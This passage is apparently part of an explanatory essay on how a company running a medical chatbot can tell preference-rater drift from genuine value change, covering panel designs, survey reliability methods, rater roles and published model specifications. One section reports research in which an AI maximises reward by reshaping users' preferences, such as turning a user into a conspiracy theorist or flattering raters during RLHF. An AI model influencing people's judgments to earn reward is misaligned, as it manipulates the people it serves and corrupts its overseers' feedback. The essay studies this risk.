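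How well feedback prevents drift is less clear. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) estimated essay scorers' severity in five successive periods while table leaders received feedback and passed it on. The scorers drifted towards the mean. But the planned comparison with a control condition failed, which the researchers blamed on contamination through the table leaders, so the study can't show whether the feedback caused the convergence.

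Exam scoring has a fixed rubric, which preference rating lacks. If the same essay gets a lower score under the same rubric, the scoring has drifted by definition. According to the Center for Assessment, a testing programme can then adjust the new scores by the average difference. It usually doesn't matter whether the old or the new scorers were more accurate, because the aim is to make the scores comparable. A company that adjusted its preference labels this way would be assuming that the original standard was still the right one. If the target values had changed, the adjustment would remove that change from the labels.

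### Crossing raters with items

Today's team may include long-serving raters whose judgments have changed and new raters who never judged like the others. The company can tell these two effects apart by having both groups judge both old and new items in the same weeks, under the same guidelines. The items come in random order so that raters can't tell which are old.

Suppose the share of cautious votes comes out as follows.

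| | First-month items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Original raters, in the first month | 70% | not yet available |
| Original raters, now | 64% | 58% |
| New raters, now | 70% | 64% |

If the original raters supply two thirds of the live labels, the live rate is two thirds of 58% plus one third of 64%, or 60%. The company can now account for the whole ten-point fall:

- The original raters changed their judgments of the old items, which took away six points.
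- The new items attract fewer cautious votes, which took away another six.
- New raters supply a third of the labels and vote for caution six points more often, which added two.

Turnover has therefore raised the rate slightly, which the company could not have seen from the live labels alone.

The new raters' 70% on old items is the most useful figure because they lived through the same six months of news and public debate as the original raters but did not spend that time rating. If values in general had moved away from caution, the new raters should have moved too. The result suggests that something about doing the job changed the original raters. That could be irritation or greater skill, so the company still has to find out whose labels are closer to the target.

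If the newcomers had also chosen caution only 64% of the time on the old items, the cause would probably be something outside the job or something both groups share, such as rewritten guidelines. A real change in values would produce that result, but so would a bias that spreads through the whole population. Such a bias may explain why later newcomers to Chatbot Arena were stricter than earlier ones.

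If the original raters and the other group agree on old answers but disagree on new ones, the original raters may have tired of something found only in the new answers.

These conclusions assume that the two groups were alike at the start. If the original raters were nurses and the newcomers are not, the newcomers' 70% might be a coincidence, since laypeople might have chosen caution 76% of the time six months ago and changed their preferences since. The company can solve this problem with a waiting list. It recruits 40 raters in the first month, picks 20 at random to start at once, and asks the other 20 to start six months later. Any difference between the groups should then come from the work or from chance, provided that few people drop out while they wait.

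The company also needs enough labels. With 1,000 labels in each cell, a difference of six points is nearly three times its standard error. With 250, it is less than one and a half times its standard error, and chance could easily produce a difference that large. Both figures assume that the labels are independent.

The share of clearly bad answers can affect how people judge borderline ones, so every rater should see the same proportion of old and new answers. Even then, raters may judge the new answers differently than they would in live work, where the old ones are missing.

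### A reference panel with time and information

Crossing raters with items doesn't test the effect of working conditions, because all the raters have the same quotas and pay. A reference panel is a separate group that judges the same items under better conditions. Its members can take as long as they want and look up the medical facts, and they have read and discussed the guidelines. If haste or ignorance explains the working raters' labels, the panel's labels should differ.

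The company also needs a panel result from the first month. If the panel now chooses caution 65% of the time and working raters choose it 60%, that shows only that the two groups differ now, and they may always have differed. The table gives two possible outcomes for a panel that started at 66%.

| | First month | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working raters | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
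| Panel, if the cause lies in the working conditions | 66% | 65% | −1 point |
| Panel, if the cause reaches both groups | 66% | 56% | −10 points |

In the first outcome, the working raters moved nine points further than the panel, so the company should look at quotas, fatigue and training. In the second, the raters and the panel moved equally, so there is no gap between them to attribute to working conditions.

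A company can learn which condition mattered by varying them one at a time instead of improving them all at once. For example, it can give a random half of the panel the same time limit as the working raters. If that half chooses caution 60% of the time and the other half 65%, time pressure explains the gap between the raters and the panel.

New information can also confound the comparison. Suppose a study of needless referrals appears in the fourth month. If the company adds it to the whole panel's reading, any change in the panel's choices between the two dates is hard to interpret. The company can instead give half the panel the original reading and half the updated one. If the first half chooses caution 65% of the time and the second half 57%, people with time to think find the study relevant. The result does not show whether the study is sound or whether it should change what the chatbot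 does.

Panel members can drift as well. If the same people serve every month, they gain experience and may tire of warnings too. Replacing members regularly limits this but changes who is on the panel, so the company should replace a few members at a time and have old and new members judge the same items for a while.

The choice of panel members matters most when values really are changing. Ratings from a panel drawn from the public will shift when public opinion shifts, as they should, but also when a frightening news story makes everyone more anxious about missed diagnoses for a month. Ratings from a panel of the company's own doctors might not change in either case. If the target is meant to follow the public's values, comparing raters with a steady panel of doctors would make a real change look like rater drift.

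### Asking the same people three times

Survey researchers have long tried to separate lasting changes in people's attitudes from noise, mainly by asking the same people the same questions at intervals. Asking only twice isn't enough. Smith and Stephenson explain in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments* that a repeated question measures error and true change together, and that the two are difficult to separate. Someone who thinks the ideal family has "five or six" children may say five in one interview and six in the next without having changed their mind.

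With a third round, researchers can separate noise from lasting change by using a formula that the sociologist David Heise published in 1969. Suppose the company gives 300 raters the same set of anchor items in the first month, three months later and six months later, and calculates each rater's share of cautious votes each time. It then correlates the raters' shares between rounds. Under Heise's model, each correlation is a product:

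- r12 = reliability × stability from round 1 to round 2
- r23 = reliability × stability from round 2 to round 3
- r13 = reliability × both stabilities

Reliability is the proportion of the variation between raters that reflects real differences rather than noise. Stability is the correlation between raters' true positions in two rounds. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities:

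reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

If neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.60 and the first and last of three rounds correlate at 0.50, reliability is (0.60 × 0.60)/0.50, or 0.72. Stability between neighbouring rounds is 0.60/0.72, or 0.83. So 28% of the variation in any one round is noise, and some raters have also made lasting changes. If all three correlations were 0.60, reliability would be 0.60 and stability would be 1, so noise alone could explain the changed answers.

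The estimates are sensitive to small errors. With 300 raters, a correlation of 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.04. If the company happened to get 0.45 instead, it would estimate reliability at 0.80 and stability at 0.75.

The formula also assumes that reliability is the same in every round and that the first round affects the third only through the second. A rater who was exhausted in the second round but recovered by the third would break the second assumption. *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) applied the formula to 265 items in the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults. Reliability averaged 0.88 for facts and 0.66 for attitudes. Reliability can't exceed 1, but the formula gave 10 for an item about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. The presidency had changed hands between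 the second and third rounds, so the same wording referred to a different administration, much as "the cautious answer" can refer to different answers in different months.

The survey methodologist Alwin points out that a consistent bias also counts as reliable variation. A rater who always leans towards longer answers will therefore look reliable.

### Do people's attitudes change for good?

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used three-round panel data from the General Social Survey (GSS) to compare two accounts of how people answer survey questions. In one, people update their views, and each new view becomes the starting point for the next. In the other, people have settled views and depart from them only temporarily. If people update, their second answer should predict the third better than their first does. If their views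 are settled, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change in about 40% of 183 items on attitudes and behaviour over the four years that each group took part. For the other items, they estimate that lasting change usually affected less than 1% of people and never more than 5%.

Kiley and Vaisey use the example of a question about whether abortion should be legal after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second rounds. If all of these changes were temporary, about half of those people, or 129, should give the new answer again in the third round. In fact 147 did, and they treat the extra 18 as the people who had changed for good.

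That figure is probably too low. Anyone who had really changed would also be among the 257, so fewer than 257 people were answering at random. If L people changed for good and half of the others repeated the new answer by chance, then

L + (257 − L)/2 = 147

and L is 37, or 1.6% of the sample. If Kiley and Vaisey calculated their other percentages in the same way, those should roughly double too. Lasting change would still be rare.

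Vaisey and Kiley (2021) later found support for the same conclusion using a different method, in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. They analysed the same items separately for three groups of respondents, giving 536 datasets. A model of settled views fitted better in 71% of these and a model of updating in 16%. The rest were inconclusive.

In the 2020 study, all six items on gay rights did show lasting change, during years when political leaders were shifting their positions on gay marriage. *Change in personal culture over the life course* also describes growing evidence from longer-running surveys that adults' attitudes change after major life events. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much they change.

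These findings give the company a modest reason to suspect that the job changed the ratings before suspecting that the raters' values changed. If few adults permanently change an attitude in two years, many raters are unlikely to do so in six months without a major event. But surveys measure broad opinions, while raters judge hundreds of specific answers, so the survey rates may not apply to them.

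Kiley and Vaisey warn that their model does not detect a shift that moves everyone in the same direction, which the company needs to detect. Heise's formula has the same limitation, because correlations depend on how raters compare with one another. If every rater's share of cautious votes fell by ten percentage points, all three correlations would stay the same and stability could still be 1. The company therefore has to check the average share as well as the correlations.

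Repeated questioning can itself change people's answers. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) reports convincing evidence of this for at least some GSS items. A company can check for it by including, in the last round, some comparable raters who have not seen the anchor items before.

Three rounds of ratings can show whether a change lasts. If raters return to their old level, a passing mood or a busy month is more likely than a change in values. A lasting change could still be either rater drift or a change in values.

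### Has the yardstick changed?

Raters may also change what they mean by a score or a word. Psychologists check for this by testing measurement invariance, which holds if answers of the same quality get the same expected score at different times. Suppose raters score answers for caution from 1 to 5, and

score = starting point + slope × actual caution + error

The company fits this formula to the scores from both months, first with the same starting point and slope and then with separate ones for each month. If the separate version fits much better, the way raters score has probably changed.

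A comparison can separate rater drift from a change in values only if something stayed fixed. If every score rises by 0.4, the answers may have become more cautious or the raters more generous, and the formula fits both explanations equally well. Researchers usually assume that the meaning of some questions stayed fixed.

Anchoring vignettes provide a fixed point more directly. A vignette is a short description of an invented case, which people score on the same scale they use for real ones. Gary King and colleagues developed the method in the early 2000s, when they asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican ones, although Mexico had recently voted out its ruling party. The respondents also scored invented people with more or less influence. When the researchers used these scores to adjust for how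 each country used the scale, the order reversed.

The medical company could write three fixed answers about chest pain and have raters score them every month.

| Fixed answer | Average caution score, first month | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient not to worry | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Suggests a check-up if the pain returns | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Tells the patient to call an ambulance | 4.5 | 4.1 |

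The answers are the same, so the fall of 0.4 must come from the raters. A new answer that gets 2.6 today is about as cautious as one that got 3.0 in the first month. This adjustment assumes that raters use the scale the same way for vignettes and live answers, and that all raters understand the vignettes alike. The first assumption may fail if raters recognise a vignette as a test.

Health researchers face a similar problem when patients rate their own quality of life before and after an illness. They call a change in the meaning of a patient's answers a response shift, and in 1999 Sprangers and Schwartz distinguished three forms of it:

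- In recalibration, the patient's standard moves. After months of severe pain, a patient may call "moderate" what they once called "severe".
- In reprioritisation, some parts of life come to matter more than others. A patient may care less about physical strength and more about time with family.
- In reconceptualisation, the idea itself changes. A patient may start to count peace of mind as part of health.

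Researchers often look for recalibration by asking patients after treatment to score their earlier condition again, but patients may misremember how they felt. Rescoring is easier for raters, because the company can show them the original answer.

All three forms can produce the fall from 70% to 60%. Suppose raters judge the cautious answer two points higher for caution, each point adds 0.60 to the log-odds of choosing it, and the bolder answer's greater clarity takes away 0.35. The log-odds are then 0.60 × 2 − 0.35, or 0.85, which gives the original 70%. They could fall to 0.41 in any of these ways:

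- Recalibration: raters now see a gap in caution of only 1.27 points, and each point still adds 0.60.
- Reprioritisation: raters still see a gap of two points, but each point adds only 0.38.
- Reconceptualisation: raters have begun to read "helpful" as "reassuring", which takes away another 0.44.

Reprioritisation most resembles a change in values, because the raters see the same qualities as before but weigh them differently. Recalibration is closer to a change in a measuring instrument. If it moves the scores of both answers equally, the choice between them stays the same. Reconceptualisation could result from a misreading of the guidelines or from the company's decision to redefine what it wants.

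To tell rater drift from a change in values, the company can ask raters to score each answer for caution and clarity as well as choose between answers, and then estimate how much each quality affects the choices. Raters may adjust their scores to justify a choice they have already made, so it is better to have different people do the scoring.

Even a clear reprioritisation would not prove that values had changed, because raters who are irritated by warnings also give caution less weight. The evidence for a change in values would be stronger if new raters and an unhurried reference panel gave caution the same reduced weight.

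### Reading the results together

The table shows which explanation each result supports. If the public's values really change, the judgments of a reference panel drawn from the public will change too, so the company shouldn't treat that as a fault in the panel.

| Result | Explanation it favours | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters judge old items as before and new items differently | Mix shift | A reaction to something found only in the new answers |
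| Original raters have moved on old items, and newcomers match the first month's rate | Drift caused by the job | Learning that improved the labels, or different recruitment |
| Original raters and newcomers have moved equally on old items | A change in the public's values | New guidelines, or a bias that both groups share |
| Working raters have moved and the reference panel has not | Haste, fatigue or poor information | A panel that doesn't represent the people whose values count |
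| Working raters and the reference panel have moved together | A change in the public's values | New facts, a passing scare, or drift in the panel as well |
| Only panel members who read new evidence have moved | A response to that evidence | A one-sided or mistaken summary of it |
| Raters return to their earlier level | Noise or a passing state | A change in values that later reversed |
| Fixed vignettes get different scores | Recalibration | Raters who have learned to recognise the vignettes |
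| Vignette scores are steady, but caution counts for less in choices | Reprioritisation, possibly a change in values | Lasting irritation with warnings |

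## When should a change in people's judgments change the target?

Suppose the comparisons all point to a lasting change in values: the original raters, newcomers and an unhurried reference panel all give caution less weight than they did six months ago. The company with the medical chatbot then knows that people sincerely judge differently, but whether it should train the chatbot on the new judgments depends on why it consults raters.

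### What the raters are there to do

Under each of the roles that Coyne distinguishes, the same fall from 70% to 60% means something different.

Raters in the role Coyne calls extension apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The researchers also used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off when choosing contractors. If raters have this role, the fall is rater drift, however carefully they have thought about it, unless the designers have changed their minds too. Raters might persuade the designers with a good argument, but the target would then change because the designers accepted the argument.

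Raters can instead supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a warning helps patients with a certain symptom. Suppose 100 nurses judge the same pair of answers, and each has a 55% chance of picking the better one. If the company had no opinion beforehand and 70 nurses choose the cautious answer, the odds that it is better are about 3,000 to one. If 60 choose it, the odds are still about 55 to one, so a drop from 70 to 60 weakens the case for caution but doesn't reverse it.

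Those odds assume that the nurses judge independently. If they had all read the same news article, their 100 votes might be worth only five independent ones, and a three-to-two split would give odds of 1.2 to one. The later votes should also count for more if the nurses have learned something and for less if they are tired.

Raters may also be evidence of what a community believes or prefers, in which case the 60% is itself the finding. If the company wants the chatbot to match the public's attitude to medical risk, and a representative sample has moved by ten points, the target has moved by the same amount, whether or not the public is right. A hired team of raters is seldom a representative sample, so the same fall in its labels would be much weaker evidence that the public's attitude has changed.

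Finally, raters may have authority, meaning their decision gives the company a reason to act even if it disagrees. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. Its members must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the company must have agreed to let them decide. If they then change their minds, the company is bound by the change, as long as they are still applying a reasonable idea of what "harmful" or "helpful" means.

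How the company must respond to a change in people's judgments depends on the voting rule. Under majority rule, which Coyne describes as the usual default, a drop in support for the cautious answer from 70% to 60% changes nothing, because that answer wins until its support falls below half. If the group has decided that training should reflect how divided people are, the same drop cuts the extra reward for caution by about half.

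Coyne recommends choosing the role according to the question. Whether a dose is correct is a factual matter, so the company should seek evidence from people who know. Whether a phrase is offensive depends on what a community thinks, so the company should sample that community. When reasonable people keep disagreeing and no fact would settle the matter, either the designers or a representative group can decide. Designers have the stronger claim to decide matters of style, because the product is theirs, and the public has the stronger claim to decide political controversies.

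A single vote for "the cautious answer" combines answers to several of these questions. One is the factual question of how often chest pain signals a heart attack. Another is a value judgment about how many needless hospital trips are worth making to catch one heart attack in time. Coyne therefore suggests splitting the task into separate judgments and treating each in its own way, though someone still has to decide how to weigh them.

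A company can't consistently claim that its raters represent the public while removing those who disagree with its own labels. Coyne warns that such a company would seem to share responsibility for its chatbot's behaviour while keeping control of it. The same problem arises over time if a company calls a shift "the public's view" when it likes the result and "drift" when it doesn't. The company should decide whether its raters are there to represent the public before it looks at which way their labels have moved.

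### Changed beliefs and changed values

People's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their values. *Choosing for changing selves I*, a philosophy blog post, gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk, which depends on how likely rain seems and on how much the walker cares about staying dry and having free hands. Someone who stops carrying an umbrella may have seen a better forecast or may have stopped minding the rain.

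The same is true of raters. Suppose the cautious answer sends the patient to a doctor, and raters score its advantage over the bolder answer as

score gap = p × benefit − (1 − p) × cost

Here p is the chance that the patient needs a doctor, the benefit is what a necessary visit achieves, and the cost is the worry and expense of a needless one. With p at 10%, a benefit of 13 and a cost of 0.5, the gap is 0.1 × 13 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.85, and the cautious answer gets 70% of votes.

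Two changes would bring that down to 60%. Raters might come to believe that only 6.7% of such patients need a doctor, which lowers the gap to about 0.40. Or they might still believe 10% do but mind needless visits about twice as much, which raises the penalty to 0.99 and lowers the gap to 0.41.

The company can ask raters for their estimate of p. If their beliefs have changed, it can check them against medical records. If the true figure is still 10%, the new labels are based on a mistake, and the company should not follow them, even if the raters are sincere. If it is 6.7%, the chatbot should send fewer of these patients to a doctor, although nobody's basic values have changed.

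Medical records can't show whether raters are right to mind needless visits more than they used to. Philosophers call this kind of change fundamental because it doesn't follow from any new belief about the world. A fundamental change gives the company a reason to move the target if the raters are a representative group with authority, but not if they were hired to apply the designers' judgment.

The distinction is harder to draw in practice. A rater who has spent a night in an emergency department for nothing has learned both how often that happens and what it is like, and may be unable to separate the two. The blog post raises a similar difficulty about deciding whether to become a parent. A person who expects parenthood to change their values has to choose between using their current values and their later ones to make the decision, and the two may lead to different choices.

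### Judging a change by its cause

One way to assess a fundamental change is to ask how it came about. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from reflection or new information and to ignore those that come from fatigue or wandering attention. This test is useful because the company doesn't have to decide whether the new values are better than the old ones, a decision that would have to rely on one set or the other.

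The AI researcher Nora Ammann develops a version of the test in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. Ammann argues that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI developers therefore have a duty to ensure their systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

Ammann proposes judging a change by self-determination, meaning how far people direct the change themselves and could slow, stop or redirect it. For example, one person suspects jazz is worth getting to know, goes to concerts for several weeks and comes to love it. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Both end up with the same taste, but only the first could have stopped at any point. A third person watches whatever a recommendation system plays and becomes obsessed with jazz within weeks. Ammann finds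 this case unclear because nobody forced the viewer, but the system may exploit habits that are hard to break.

By this standard, raters who change their minds after reading studies of needless referrals and arguing about them have changed legitimately. The change is not legitimate if raters stop choosing long answers because the company pays them per comparison, or if they pick up a preference without noticing from the chatbot whose answers they read all day.

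The best objection is that a good cause is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. A person with depression who takes medication may come to value things differently without reasoning their way there, and most people would not call that change illegitimate. Careful reflection can also lead people to a worse view. Ammann accepts that the criterion will rule out some good changes, but thinks this is worthwhile to guard against much worse ones.

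A change in judgments can also have mixed causes, since long practice can make a rater both tired of warnings and better at spotting useless ones. Shorter shifts would remove the fatigue but not the experience.

### Whether people stand by it

A company could instead show raters their earlier and recent choices, give them time to think, and ask which they would want a chatbot to learn from. Raters who were merely tired will often reject their recent choices, while those who have changed their minds should be able to defend them.

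This test fails when the process that changed people's preferences also changed their opinion of that process. Cult members, for example, usually approve of the cult. The company could instead ask what people would endorse if they were fully informed and thinking clearly, but somebody has to decide what counts as thinking clearly, and different definitions may lead to different conclusions.

The failure matters most when the chatbot itself caused the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that developers who measure success only by how well a system satisfies people's expressed preferences can't tell a system that respects people's choices from one that has shaped what they want.

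### AI that shapes the judgments it is trained on

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about health, which satisfies her more than encouraging good habits would. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content. She endorses the result, though it would have horrified her at the start.

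Researchers usually model an AI's decisions with a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, the actions available, a rule for how each action changes the situation, and one fixed reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. A plan's total score is then

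total = sum over all steps of R_θ(situation, action, next situation)

The formula gives no answer until someone decides whose θ to use. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no plan is best under every θ the person could reach.

They illustrate this with Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The first time the AI shows him one, his reward is −100. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at +100. If each step is scored by the values Bob holds at that step, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps scores −100 + 100 × (H − 1), or 100 × (H − 2), while leaving him alone scores zero. The AI therefore does best by converting him whenever H is greater than 2.

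Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose judgment counts.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI gains by converting Bob if it has more than two steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The AI gains by converting Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one |
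| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that path, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must leave the natural course of their preferences unchanged | Often the only permitted plan is to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with the AI looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
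| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the AI | When those selves disagree strongly, only doing nothing qualifies |

An AI that serves a fixed set of preferences can lead someone to reject them. Carroll and colleagues explain this with the case of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to pursue it, but once he becomes a poet, he hates it and rejects his original wish.

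An AI that plans only one step ahead has less incentive to influence people, because many kinds of influence take time to increase its reward. But it also misses long-term harms. Clickbait pleases a reader at once and erodes their trust later, so only an AI that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in simple settings where a person can change only once and permanently, an AI that plans far enough ahead will be favoured by real-time reward for causing the change if it can earn a higher average reward afterwards than before.

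They suggest that standard RLHF resembles the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after it has influenced them. An answer that flatters a rater or hides a weakness can become the preferred one by changing how the rater judges.

The medical company faces the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose its chatbot becomes more reassuring, millions of people get used to that, and a survey finds that the public cares less about warnings. Moving the target to match would reward the chatbot for having changed people's minds, but keeping the original target for good would lock in views that people might have outgrown anyway. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that widely used systems with fixed targets could slow a society's moral development by tying users to older values. Retraining on fresh labels may not help because, as Carroll and colleagues point out,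 people whose preferences a system has already shaped may ask for more of the same.

The company could survey people who have never used the chatbot, as a rough guide to how views would have changed without it. If their views have changed as much as users' views have, the chatbot is unlikely to be the cause. But people who avoid a popular chatbot may differ from its users in other ways, and they still hear users' views.

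The eight objectives show that each simple rule can fail, but the examples are deliberately small, so they don't show how often the rules would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI's developers know every reward function and how each one changes. They argue that this assumption makes their conclusion stronger, because even perfect knowledge of people's preferences would not settle which ones to serve.

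The mathematics alone also cannot distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose the AI urges Bob to do exercises that he hates at first and later enjoys. The numbers could be the same as in the conspiracy example, but many people would approve of this influence. Developers need to know what the influence consists of and judge whether it is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that developers can make this judgment, because people already help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose wishes count.

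### Who has adopted the change?

The company can also wait until somebody with the right to decide has accepted the new standard. That might be a regulator for a drug's safety, the company itself for the chatbot's tone, and a representative assembly for a contested question of values. This is the easiest test to apply, because such a decision normally has a date and a written text. Waiting also keeps the training process from adopting a new value merely because the latest labels favour it.

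The main objection is that a formal decision can be wrong, or can come from people with a weak claim to make it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is an example. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen outsiders reviewed the text, including a California judge and a Vatican official. One of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly accepts that this is not a constitution "flowing from the governed". Anthropic clearly has the right to decide how to train its own product, but it is much less clear that this entitles it to settle contested moral questions for everyone who uses Claude.

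A decision-making body is exposed to the same influences as raters. If the medical company's advisers spend their days reading the chatbot's answers, or base their decision mainly on the latest labels, their approval adds little independent support for the change.

### Target changes on record

OpenAI's labelling instructions for InstructGPT are an early, incomplete record of a target. The written priorities for producing training data differed from those for the final evaluation, so a researcher with both texts can see that raters should have judged differently in the two tasks. But OpenAI's researchers also answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, according to a passage of theirs that Coyne quotes, and those answers were part of the standard too. To tell whether a contractor drifted, a researcher would need the dated chat log as well as the instructions.

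OpenAI now keeps a much fuller public record. It released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it repeatedly since. The revisions below come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The last column is an inference about which preference labels each change should affect if raters follow the new text.

| Date | Main changes | Labels that should change |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | "Safe completion" replaces the earlier style of refusal; new principles for agents that act on a user's behalf | Flat refusals should lose more often to answers that help within safe limits |
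| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on self-harm now also covers delusions and mania; a new section discourages emotional reliance on the assistant | Answers that reinforce ungrounded beliefs, or draw users away from other people, should lose more often |
| 18 December 2025 | New principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Choices in conversations with teenagers |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer guidance on relationships with teenagers and on false premises; a new section on capabilities and limits | Choices where the user's question contains a mistake, or where the assistant might overstate what it can do |

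A public consultation contributed to the September 2025 revision. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

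OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about the public's preferences but had no authority over the outcome. OpenAI also acknowledges that it chose the prompts, included only people who could read English, and didn't show participants the final proposals. The 80% may also overstate support for the written principles, because the ranking model had already learned from human preference data.

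According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and a group drawn from departments such as research, safety, policy and legal gives final approval. OpenAI argues that publishing the rules helps people tell a bug from an intended feature, and forces the company to make changes explicitly.

Anthropic made a larger change all at once in January 2026, when it replaced a list of separate principles with a long explanation of the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but doesn't mention consulting the general public. The company calls the new constitution its final authority on how Claude should behave.

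Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that being too cautious is as real a risk as being harmful. They suggest that training Claude to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotions, even when this doesn't serve the person, might teach it to care more about protecting itself than about that person. A rater who followed this reasoning would vote against some warnings that they would have favoured under a more defensive standard.

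### Measuring drift against a written target

Dated guidelines let the company check new labels against something other than its raters' past behaviour. For each comparison the raters made, it can ask which answer the guidelines in force that day supported. It can also check whether the labels changed only where the guidelines did.

Suppose that in the fourth month the company revises its guidance on colds, telling raters to favour reassurance, but doesn't change its guidance on chest pain. Raters judge as many questions about colds as about chest pain.

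| Topic | Guidance | Cautious votes before the revision | Cautious votes after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colds | Revised | 60% | 45% |
| Chest pain | Unchanged | 80% | 75% |
| Both together | | 70% | 60% |

The company asked for fewer votes for caution on colds, but not on chest pain. If mix shift, turnover and chance don't explain the fall on chest pain, the company should treat it as suspected drift. Some of the fall on colds may be drift too. In log-odds, votes for caution fell by 0.29 on chest pain and 0.61 on colds, so if the same drift affected both topics, it accounts for nearly half of the fall on colds. Raters may instead have wrongly applied the new advice about colds to chest pain. The company should correct that too, but the cause would be unclear guidelines rather than tired raters.

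OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. Raters may also receive new instructions some time after a company changes its target. Labels made in between can be faithful to the old instructions but wrong by the new standard, so the company needs to record both dates and keep the old versions of its target and instructions. OpenAI notes that its older models score slightly worse on its tests partly because the tests apply newer policies, and old labels would look worse for the same reason.

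Vague guidelines limit what the company can measure. OpenAI's example is a rule that its model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Careful readers could interpret that rule in many ways, so it could support different rankings. To estimate how many cases its own guidelines leave unsettled, the medical company could have two advisers apply them separately to the same 100 pairs. Two people guessing would agree half the time, so if the advisers disagree on 25 pairs, the guidelines may fail to settle as many as 50. Raters could switch from the cautious answer to the bolder one on ten of those, lowering the number of cautious choices from 70 to 60, without breaking any rule.

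More detailed rules would leave less open to interpretation, but Askell and colleagues deliberately rely more on judgment because rules can't anticipate every case and can do harm when people follow them rigidly. They expect their text to be unclear or even contradictory in places. Relying on judgment helps the target adapt to new cases but makes drift harder to measure. A company can recover some precision by adding dated worked examples, as OpenAI does in the Model Spec. Anthropic also uses more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, so anyone checking for drift in medical labels would need the guidelines that were in force when the labels were made.

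Outdated guidelines, like outdated gold-standard labels, make the best-informed raters seem to have drifted. Even a company that often revises its guidelines will have some outdated ones. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec used to include advice to show the working before the answer on hard calculations. Newer models learned to do this without the advice, and in August 2026 OpenAI removed guidance written for the older generation of models. When well-informed raters keep departing from a guideline on the same point, the company should check whether the guideline is wrong.

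A company that rewrites its rules whenever its labels change can turn any drift into official policy, and a check against the latest version won't detect it. OpenAI says that when training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Model Spec, it may adjust either the behaviour or the Spec. Adjusting the Spec can be right, because the behaviour is sometimes better than the rule. To keep drift from becoming policy, a company should record a reason for each revision that would still hold if the labels had not changed, such as a new medical study or a decision by a representative panel.

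## What should be done after an alarm?

After an alarm, the company has to work out the most likely cause of the shift before it changes anything, because a remedy for one cause can make another worse. Factories and laboratories keep written plans for responding to alarms. *Remedial actions*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US measurement institute, advises laboratories to repeat the measurement, replace the affected results, look for drift in recent data, and set new limits if they can't bring the process back under control.

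No published procedure appears to cover preference labels. The order below combines that industrial advice with the comparisons that can separate rater drift from a change in values.

1. Check the data and the chart. A software update may have swapped the two answers on the screen, or someone may have replaced the supposedly frozen reward model. Collect fresh judgments on anchor items to see whether the shift persists.
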